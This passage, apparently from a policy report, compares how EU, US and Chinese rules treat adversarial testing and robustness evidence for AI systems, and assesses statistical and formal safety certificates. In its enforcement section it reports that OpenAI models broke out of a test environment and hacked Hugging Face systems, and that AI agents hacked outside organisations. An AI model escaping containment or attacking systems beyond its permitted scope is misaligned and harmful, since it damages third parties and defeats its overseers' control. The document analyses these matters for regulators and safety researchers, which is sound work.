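New attacks do not trigger a new assessment either, because under Article 43 only changes to the system can do so. Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap by requiring providers to monitor their systems after sale, and to correct or withdraw a system if they have reason to believe it no longer complies. The monitoring plan is part of the technical file, so a provider could state there how it will watch for new attacks and which ones would lead it to test again.

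### A technical file for a tunnel camera

Suppose a company sells an image classifier that raises an alarm when a vehicle stops in a road tunnel. It is high-risk under Annex III because it is a safety component in road traffic, and the company can assess it without a notified body. An attacker might tamper with the video feed or disguise a vehicle. The company uses randomized smoothing and hires a red team. All figures in this example are invented.

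For the certificate, the company tests 10,000 pictures that it has already labelled. The smoothed classifier labels 94% of them correctly, and 81% are both correct and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The sampling error on the 81% is about 0.8 percentage points either way. Each picture has at most a 0.1% chance of being given a radius that is too large, so the company should expect no more than about ten such errors.

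The red team's four members work for 20 days, or 640 hours in total, with full access to the network. In a closed tunnel, they cover the back of a stopped van with a printed pattern, and the classifier misses the van in 9 of 30 trials. After the company retrains the network on pictures of such patterns, the classifier misses the van in 1 of 30 trials.

| Legal requirement | Smoothing certificate | Red-team report |
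|---|---|---|
| State the accuracy in the instructions (Article 15(3)) | 94% on unaltered pictures, with the vote running | Nothing |
| Be as resilient as possible to errors and faults (Article 15(4)) | Little, because shifting every colour value by one brightness step already exceeds the radius | Little, unless the team also tried dirt, glare or a broken camera |
| Be resilient against outsiders who try to alter outputs (Article 15(5), first sentence) | For 81% of test pictures, no change to the feed within the radius alters the label | What four people with full access achieved in 640 hours, including attacks outside the radius |
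| Take measures against adversarial examples (Article 15(5), last sentence) | Prevention, within the radius | Whether operators noticed the attack, and how the company corrected the weakness |
| Include signed and dated test reports (Annex IV) | Network version, noise level, number of copies and error rate | Team's access, hours, methods, successful attacks and repeat tests |

Because the correction changed the network, the company has to count the votes again for the file. At six seconds per picture, the speed of the fastest smoothing method described earlier, this would take one graphics card about 17 hours. The repeat test of the van is weak evidence, because one miss in 30 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 15%, and the team tested only the pattern it already knew.

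The company must still explain why these results amount to an "appropriate" level of security. Locherer and colleagues recommend an assurance argument, which breaks a broad claim such as "the system is acceptably safe" into smaller claims and gives reasons and evidence for each. The certificate would support a claim about tampering with the video feed, and the red-team report would support a claim about disguised vehicles. A reader could then see which claims lack evidence.

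They also suggest indicators that show when a claim has stopped being true. For example, if a system that detects people missed someone in more than five successive frames, that would trigger an investigation. The tunnel company could use a similar indicator for vehicles that human operators spot and the classifier misses.

### Adversarial testing of the most powerful models

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with standardised, up-to-date methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other security breaches.

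Article 55 therefore specifies a type of evidence, which Article 15 does not. A provider could add a formal proof about one of its filters to its documentation, but the proof would not replace the required testing. Article 55 sets no pass mark. A provider does not break the law merely by finding a universal jailbreak, but it might by failing to look for one or by ignoring one it finds.

Under Annex XI, the provider must also describe in detail its evaluation methods and results and, where applicable, any internal or external red teaming. It must keep this documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The public has no general right to see it.

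The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. It lists red teaming among the accepted ways to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks and experiments on how much it helps people carry out a dangerous task. Safeguards must hold up under attacks such as jailbreaking. Testers must also try to match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model, which addresses a common weakness of red-team evidence.

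The Code requires a company to use independent outside evaluators as well as its own testers, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case, the company must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Companies must complete a full risk assessment before release. They must update their report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines the report's conclusions, such as further training, new tools, a serious incident or a development that casts doubt on earlier tests. A newly published jailbreak could require a company to reassess a model that has not changed, which Article 43 does not require for high-risk systems. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

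Providers may rely on the Code to show how they meet their duties if the Commission has judged it adequate. Signing it does not give them a presumption of compliance, as the European Parliament and Council state in the Omnibus. Providers that do not follow the Code must show compliance another way.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes closest to a legal test of jailbreak resistance. It covers AI systems designed to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and any other system for which such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

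According to the Omnibus's preamble, adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must consider foreseeable ways to get around the safeguards without significant technical modification of the system. They must also take reasonable corrective action when people report that someone has done so.

A red-team report fits this test well. A jailbreak that works repeatedly is direct evidence that the output is reproducible, and a record of competent but unsuccessful attacks helps a provider argue that its safeguards are adequate. A certificate against 20 added tokens would help much less, because foreseeable attacks include rewording the request. The preamble states that the ban does not prevent legitimate red teaming to check whether a system complies, which protects testers who might otherwise risk breaking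 the law.

### The first enforcement questions

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and hacked into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the AI Office. By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

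The Commission then sent both companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

These questions concern events and company practices, not certified radii or attack success rates. They also point to the danger that testing itself can cause harm, which a file of test results can easily miss. Article 55 requires model evaluations, and in July an evaluation caused the harm. A regulator reading such a file needs to know how the company contained the model during testing as well as what the tests found.

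The answers to the information requests come from the companies under investigation. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results, and to follow up the requests with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

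The Commission already has some of the legal powers it would need. The Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to do so. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to examine AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model. The Commission would still need testers at least as skilled as a company's own to repeat that company's red-team tests.

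## American and Chinese rules on testing

The EU requires adversarial testing of the most powerful AI models. The United States had a narrower federal rule for less than fifteen months. Its main rules now come from the states, which require companies to publish summaries of their own assessments. China sets a pass mark and specifies how many questions a tester should ask. Neither the United States nor China requires a proof that a system resists attack.

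### The federal order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition covers harmful or unexpected behaviour as well as deliberate misuse.

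The order required companies to report red-team results to the federal government. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and to models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations.

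The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was supposed to write guidelines for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for one of these dangers had no results to report on it. The order set no pass mark, so a company could report a terrible result and still comply. The order defined one mathematical guarantee, which "provably" limits the exposure of personal data, but it defined no similar guarantee for resistance to attack.

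President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Aona's *US Executive Order 14110*, a reference page for compliance staff, warns companies not to treat the order's instructions as current requirements.

NIST's documents remain available, but companies do not have to follow them. Its AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, recommends that organisations test AI systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, and that they evaluate and document the systems' security. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. NIST's catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, came out in a new edition in March 2025, two months after the revocation. It warns about the limits of formal verification and red teaming. A company can use both documents to plan its tests, but neither contains a pass-or-fail test.

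### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The law applies to developers of models that used more than 10^26 operations in training, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It covers only "catastrophic" risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

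*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce such risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

The law does not require a red team, and a company could comply by stating that no outsiders were involved. The company also does not have to publish how long testers worked, how skilled they were, what access they had or how often their attacks succeeded. Readers need these details to interpret a failed attack. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* also lets companies remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each removal as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full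 version for five years. Removing the details of a working jailbreak is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the result.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
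| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Description of safety practices | How the company "approaches" them | "In detail", how the company "handles" them |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
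| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also creates an office that can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. That office could ask for the missing details about red teams without waiting for a new law.

In both states, a new jailbreak is not a critical safety incident by itself, but it becomes one if, for example, it leads to catastrophic harm. A company that learns anyone can bypass its safeguards could therefore have no duty to report an incident.

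### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed another order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

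Members of Congress have drafted at least two such bills. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. These powers and duties would give test results much greater legal weight. There was still no federal standard in early December, when *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) was predicting that the midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

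### What an inaccurate disclosure could cost

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it. Suppose a company reports that its safeguards withstood 3,000 hours of red teaming, but does not mention that the testers attacked a prototype much stricter than the product on sale. The statement could mislead readers about the product even though the number is correct.

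The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Otherwise, the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while revising the bill. New York made similar cuts, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

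A company can also face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, which makes a detailed promise riskier than a vague one. If it promises two weeks of outside red teaming before every release and skips it, it has broken the law, even though the law never required the red teaming.

Most companies' safety promises are already vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. Stelling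 and colleagues also note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53.

A discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* on the forum LessWrong raises the related objection that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to say less about catastrophic risk. The mandatory reports limit this effect because companies cannot omit the required summaries, though they can keep them short.

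### The Federal Trade Commission

The state laws cover only catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a much wider range of claims, including a false claim that a security camera resists adversarial examples.

In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. A subpoena demands information and does not establish that a company has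 broken the law.

Under long-standing FTC policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive. Good faith is therefore a weaker defence here than under SB 53.

The academic defences described earlier show how a robustness claim could fail this standard. A company that advertised Meta SecAlign as "blocking 98% of attacks" could have cited the original tests, but buyers would reasonably have expected protection against adaptive attacks, which nearly always succeeded. The company would be safer naming the attacks it had tested. "Certified robust" carries the same risk if the advertisement doesn't state the size of change that the certificate covers.

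### The Chinese question banks

China's rules contain many of the numbers that American laws leave out. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) comes from the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It tells companies to assess a service and submit the report when they file the service with the authorities. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Both documents describe the same three tests of a model's answers:

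| What the test measures | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Update interval for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for each check | At least 90% acceptable | Monthly |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | Monthly |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | No separate interval |

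Under the 2024 document, people grade one sample of 1,000 answers, a keyword search grades a second, and a classification program grades a third. Each sample must score at least 90%. The newer standard requires one check by people and one by software. Companies must also maintain a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

The third test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, as well as on gender, age and health.

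The 31 listed risks mostly concern whether content is lawful and acceptable. They include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and invasion of privacy. Chemical and biological weapons do not have their own category, although under the 2024 document companies should pay attention to them. A pass is therefore weak evidence about the dangers that concern red teams at Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute.

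The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the text of the newer standard, puts the 90% mark among its main requirements, but the refusal rates, sample sizes and monthly updates are in an appendix marked "for reference". The letters GB/T also indicate that the standard is recommended rather than mandatory. In a note on the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

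### What 900 acceptable answers show

Suppose a model gets the lowest passing score, 900 acceptable answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Its estimated failure rate is 10%, but the score could be partly luck. A model with a true failure rate of 11.7% would do at least this well about one time in twenty, so a tester can state with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 11.7%.

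The next table shows how often models with different failure rates would pass one check, assuming that the questions are independent and the grading is correct:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The sample is large enough to detect most models that fall clearly below the pass threshold. But the threshold is lenient enough that a model giving an unacceptable answer to one question in twelve will nearly always pass.

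Ordinary users should see far fewer failures than the 90% mark allows. The question bank concentrates on sensitive subjects, while most people ask about things like recipes or homework. The mark also applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter removes bad ones. The test cannot measure how many failures ordinary users will see, because its questions are not a random sample of real use.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The bank needs only 50 questions on each of the most serious risks, or 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could fail every question on three of these risks, including the promotion of terrorism, and still score about 92.5% if its other answers were acceptable. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 covered a given risk, a model that answered all 20 and refused the rest would pass about 95% of the time.

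The result is even less informative about attackers. If a model fails on 10% of the bank, an unskilled attacker who picks questions from it at random has a 95% chance of getting an unacceptable answer within 29 tries. An adaptive attacker would also reword each question after seeing the model's response. The sampling rules do not require testers to do this, and re-tests of published defences show that results from a fixed list of attacks can be badly misleading.

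The newer standard requires companies to continuously monitor what users type for injection attacks, data theft and adversarial inputs. Under its appendix, however, the assessor checks this by reviewing the company's documents and logs, not by attacking the model.

### Clarity, gaming and staleness

Chinese rules set the number of test questions and the passing score, while American rules leave each company to decide what to test and what counts as a good result. The Chinese passing score is less precise than it looks, because graders may disagree about whether an answer harms the national image or violates business ethics. An American disclosure can contain much better evidence, such as a detailed account of how experts tried to get a model's help with a biological weapon, but only if the company chooses to provide it.

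Both systems are easy to game because the company controls the evidence. In China, it can write the questions, test its own model and grade the answers. The newer standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model, and its rules for the final test do not require companies to keep those questions out of training. A model could therefore learn the expected answers without becoming safer on other questions. The 2024 document does hold senior people accountable for an in-house assessment, which the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal compliance must sign. In California, a company can choose easy tests or summarise difficult ones favourably, as long as it does not breach the ban on misleading statements.

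Chinese test questions should stay more current, since companies are supposed to update the question banks every month. But the rules set no minimum number of changes, so replacing one question might be enough. The Chinese standard also requires companies to have a procedure for repeating the assessment after "important" model updates, but it does not define "important". California's SB 53 requires a new report when a company releases a new or substantially modified model, and a review of the company's framework at least once a year. If someone publishes a jailbreak the day after release, neither country's rules automatically require a new test. The Chinese standard does require companies to deal promptly with safety problems that their monitoring finds. Under SB 53, the original report can stay online unchanged until the next substantial modification.

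## Proposals for a quantitative or formally proved certificate

China's 90% pass mark applies to a model's answers to a question bank that the company can write itself. Researchers have proposed certificates that would support stronger claims. Some would set an upper bound on how often a system fails under random disturbances or a specified attack. The most ambitious would prove that a system's actions have acceptable consequences.

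### An acceptable failure rate, fixed in advance

In Levy and Perl's certificate, a public authority first sets the permitted failure rate, δ, and the range of disturbances, ε, and a tester then checks the system against them.

They compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society will tolerate but does not make every driver safe. The EU's AI Act leaves such thresholds to developers. Under the proposed scheme, the authority would set the threshold instead of the developer, and would have to defend its choice in public.

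The second stage uses two tools that Levy had already developed with colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. RoMA estimates the failure rate around a single input, and gRoMA combines the results for many inputs.

### How RoMA estimates rare failures

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. RoMA tries to manage with about a thousand by measuring how close each trial came to failing. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe four steps:

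1. The program makes random alterations to an image, all within ε.
2. It runs each altered copy through the network and records the highest confidence given to any wrong label.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. If they do, it uses the curve to calculate how often a score would exceed a threshold, such as 60%.

In one example with 10,000 copies, the scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of random disturbances should produce a score above it. Wrong labels with confidence below the threshold do not count as failures, because Levy and Katz expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is that low.

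A tester could find a 4% failure rate by counting failures. The curve is useful for rarer failures, but it is also hardest to check for those. A rate of one in a billion corresponds to a threshold six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely contains a score more than four standard deviations from it.

Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 causes a confident mistake, while the rest give scores on a narrow bell curve. A sample of 1,000 disturbances would miss the mistake 90% of the time, and the failure rate estimated from the fitted curve could then be one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to a certificate for an unsafe system.

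### When the scores do not follow a bell curve

On small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the scores followed a normal distribution for fewer than 13% of images. For the rest, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, and chooses the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal distribution. It transforms the threshold in the same way, so the same scores still count as failures. With this step, RoMA produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. In the remaining cases, it stopped and reported "Fail".

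That message means RoMA could not measure the failure rate, not that the network is unsafe. According to Levy and Katz, a tester can sometimes avoid the message by taking more samples or choosing other images. A regulator should be wary when a tester chooses other images, because the images with unusual scores may be those where the network is weakest.

As alternatives, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε to conditions in which the scores are normally distributed and listing everything else as uncertified, or checking every possible input, which is feasible only for small sets. For language models, they suggest replacing words with similar ones instead of adding random typing errors, because the scores are then normally distributed more often. But a chatbot certified against synonyms could still fail on misspellings. Changing ε after seeing the results also weakens the first stage, in which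 the authority is supposed to fix ε in advance.

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) tested both kinds of change on two versions of BERT, a small language model, classifying sentences as positive or negative. With similar words, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. With typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation.

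The researchers then tested every possible one-letter error. The first version kept the right answer in 94.61% of cases, close to the 94.44% they had estimated from a sample. This is good evidence for using samples to estimate common failures, but it does not show that a fitted curve can predict failures too rare to appear in the sample.

### A comparison with exact counts

Levy, Ashrov and Katz also compared RoMA with Exact Count, a program that divides all possible inputs into safe and unsafe regions and calculates the exact share that fail.

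| Network | Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate | Time for exact count | Time for RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial network 1 | 20.9% | 20.8% | 13 min | 8 min |
| Artificial network 2 | 55.4% | 54.4% | 6 min | 8 min |
| Artificial network 3 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 4 min | 8 min |
| Artificial network 4 | 10.6% | 9.6% | 44 min | 8 min |
| Artificial network 5 | 50.3% | 50.5% | 62 min | 8 min |
| Artificial network 6 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 59 min | 7 min |
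| Five ACAS Xu networks | Unknown | 0.8% to 2.8% | Over 24 hours, unfinished | 10 to 15 min |

Levy and Perl cite this comparison as showing agreement within 1% on small networks such as the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. But the exact count did not finish on any of the ACAS Xu networks, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's estimates for them are. Verification tools can establish whether such a network ever violates a property, but calculating how often it does so is harder.

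All six networks whose true failure rate is known fail at least 10% of the time. An error of one percentage point matters little at that level, but it is ten million times the aviation target of one in a billion. RoMA slightly underestimated the failure rate for four of the six. A regulator should therefore treat its final figure as an estimate, although Levy and Perl describe it as an upper bound.

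### From one image to a whole category

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, ran RoMA on 100 images from each of ten categories and averaged the scores. Robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. They then used Hoeffding's inequality to limit the chance that an average was too high by more than a given amount:

chance ≤ exp(−2nt²/w²).

Here n is the number of images, t is the error they were willing to tolerate, which was five percentage points, and w is the width of the range of possible scores. A score can be anything from 0 to 1, so w should be 1, but with 100 images the formula then gives a limit of 61%, which is too high to be useful.

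The researchers instead assumed that the scores followed a bell curve and set w to ten times their standard deviation. This reduced the limit to below 0.16% for every category. But Hoeffding's inequality requires a range guaranteed to contain every score, and a single very fragile image could fall outside a range estimated from the others. The formula also accounts only for chance in which images were chosen, not for errors in RoMA's score for each one. Even if the limit holds, a tolerance of five points is very large compared with a measured failure rate of 0.09%.

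### The automatic braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They set δ at one failure per billion hours and divide this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. To get the total, they multiply the failure rate under each condition by the share of time that condition occurs, then add the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that glare occurs 5% of the time and causes four failures per billion hours while it lasts. It then contributes 0.2 failures per billion hours to the total, leaving 0.8 for scratches and noise.

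They report no measured failure rate for the braking system and describe a test on a real product as future work. RoMA measures failures per image, whereas δ is a rate per hour, so such a test would need a rule for converting one into the other. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, and one missed picture rarely causes a crash.

The number of images required is a bigger problem. With scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images to establish a rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, even if every image gets a perfect score. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could prevent a safe system from getting a certificate.

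Even a system that met this target could be easy to attack. Levy and Katz measure random disturbances, such as scratches and communication faults, because they expect a widely used system to encounter these more often than attacks. Ford and colleagues' formula implies that if noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 causes an error on a small image only once in a billion times, the nearest error is only about 0.6 from the original image, roughly a ninth of the distance to a typical noisy copy. Levy and Perl's certificate could help a developer meet the AI Act's requirement on errors and faults, but not its separate requirement on attacks.

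### Testing whether a model is unsafe under attack

Liu, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, propose a statistical certificate that involves attacks. The tester assumes that the model is unsafe (the null hypothesis) and issues a certificate only if the results are good enough to reject that assumption. In their experiments, a model counted as unsafe if an attack could turn a right answer into a wrong one for more than 10% of images.

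The tester attacks 1,000 images and calculates a p-value, an upper bound on how often an unsafe model would do this well by luck. The model passes if the p-value is at most 5%, which under the proposal's formula means the attack can succeed on at most about 80 images. This 8% is below the 10% limit to allow for luck in choosing the images. An attacker may still be able to fool a certified model on nearly one image in ten.

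Attackers can also adjust an attack's settings. NES, for example, makes small trial changes to an image to estimate which ones do the most damage, then alters the image accordingly. The attacker chooses the size of the trial changes and how far to alter the image at each step. The model must pass for every combination of these settings, so the certificate depends on the highest p-value among them.

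Trying every combination of settings would take too long, so Liu, Zhi and colleagues use a search program. In each of 50 rounds, it predicts which settings are likely to give a high p-value, tests them and updates its predictions. Because the search may miss the worst setting, their theorem requires a stricter threshold than 5%. For ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the p-value was 2.9% when the attacker could make changes of ℓ2 size up to 0.16, and 13.4% at 0.17. The 2.9% result is below 5% but may not meet the stricter threshold.

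The search covers only the settings of one attack, with a fixed limit on the size of the change. ResNet-50 withstood larger changes from SquareAttack than from NES, so its result depends on which attack the tester picks. Models did worse against AutoAttack, the standard test for published defences. A smaller network, ResNet-34, passed only for changes of up to about 0.027, around a twentieth of the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images.

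A regulator could require a list of attacks and use the highest p-value among them, which the same mathematics allows. The certificate would still not cover attacks missing from the list. Such an omission can matter a lot. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All defence did much worse against a more persistent attack than against AutoAttack.

Liu, Zhi and colleagues argue that their certificate suits the AI Act, which calls for testing against probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The certificate provides such a threshold and supports a conclusion about images beyond the 1,000 tested. But Article 15 of the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake, whichever program produced it.

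### A proof about consequences

Katz and colleagues proved what advice the ACAS Xu networks would give, but not that a drone following it would avoid a collision. For that, they would also have needed a mathematical description of how the aircraft move. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend proofs to consequences of this kind. Their approach has three parts:

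- A world model describes what would happen after each action the AI might take.
- A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that, according to the world model, the AI's actions meet the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that they will not.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that red teaming cannot provide this level of assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridge building before engineers had a good theory of structures. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% of bridges now collapse per decade.

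The approach has a major advantage against attackers because a verifier can check each action an AI proposes without analysing the network that produced it. If someone tricks the AI into proposing something dangerous, the verifier should still reject it, whatever the attacker wrote. A much simpler output check with the same advantage kept secrets safe through 15,000 automated attacks.

However, the verifier needs an exact rule, such as "keep the tank below 50 degrees" rather than "never give harmful advice". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases.

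### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that researchers can build accurate enough world models for the most serious risks. Nora Ammann answers several of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). One of these critics, Andrew Dickson, argues that any proof will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He points out that engineers verified software on the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. He also argues that a proof would need detailed data on the starting conditions.

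Safety is especially difficult to prove in biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one type of proposal would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Researchers do not yet know what all human DNA does, so they can hardly prove that a new biological design is harmless.

Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replies that a world model can be correct without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45, and that bound may be enough for the proof. Such a model is a "sound overapproximation", which covers everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot. It also needs less data on starting conditions. Ammann and Martinez Suñe reject Dickson's suggestion that the approach depends on proving a failure rate of zero,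 because a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

This answer works well for a tank of liquid but less well for people. A model that covers every way someone might react to a chatbot's message might have to allow almost any reaction, and the verifier would then reject every message. One commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible".

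Ammann's example of a table-tennis robot shows that a model can work well in practice and still fall far short of a proof. Google DeepMind trained the robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber on the bat with three extra springs. By her account, this was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error.

Small errors also accumulate. Suppose the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step. By Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, a proof that covers 100 steps holds in the real world with at least 90% probability. For 1,000 steps, this minimum falls to 37%.

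Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only if the world is predictable, in which case good enough world models must be possible. But the AI has to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a verifier has to allow for everything that could go wrong. Their stronger point is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing these down as a world model lets others examine them.

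Dalrymple has pursued the idea through the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Ammann sees current or near-term uses in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles, where engineers already have mathematical models of much of the system.

### Proving the software around a model

Engineers can already prove properties of ordinary software, but the work is slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems that prove theorems could make formal verification substantially easier.

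If an AI wrote a proof that a piece of software can never crash with a memory error, a separate program could check every step, so nobody would have to trust the AI's reasoning. A person would still have to check that the theorem described the right property.

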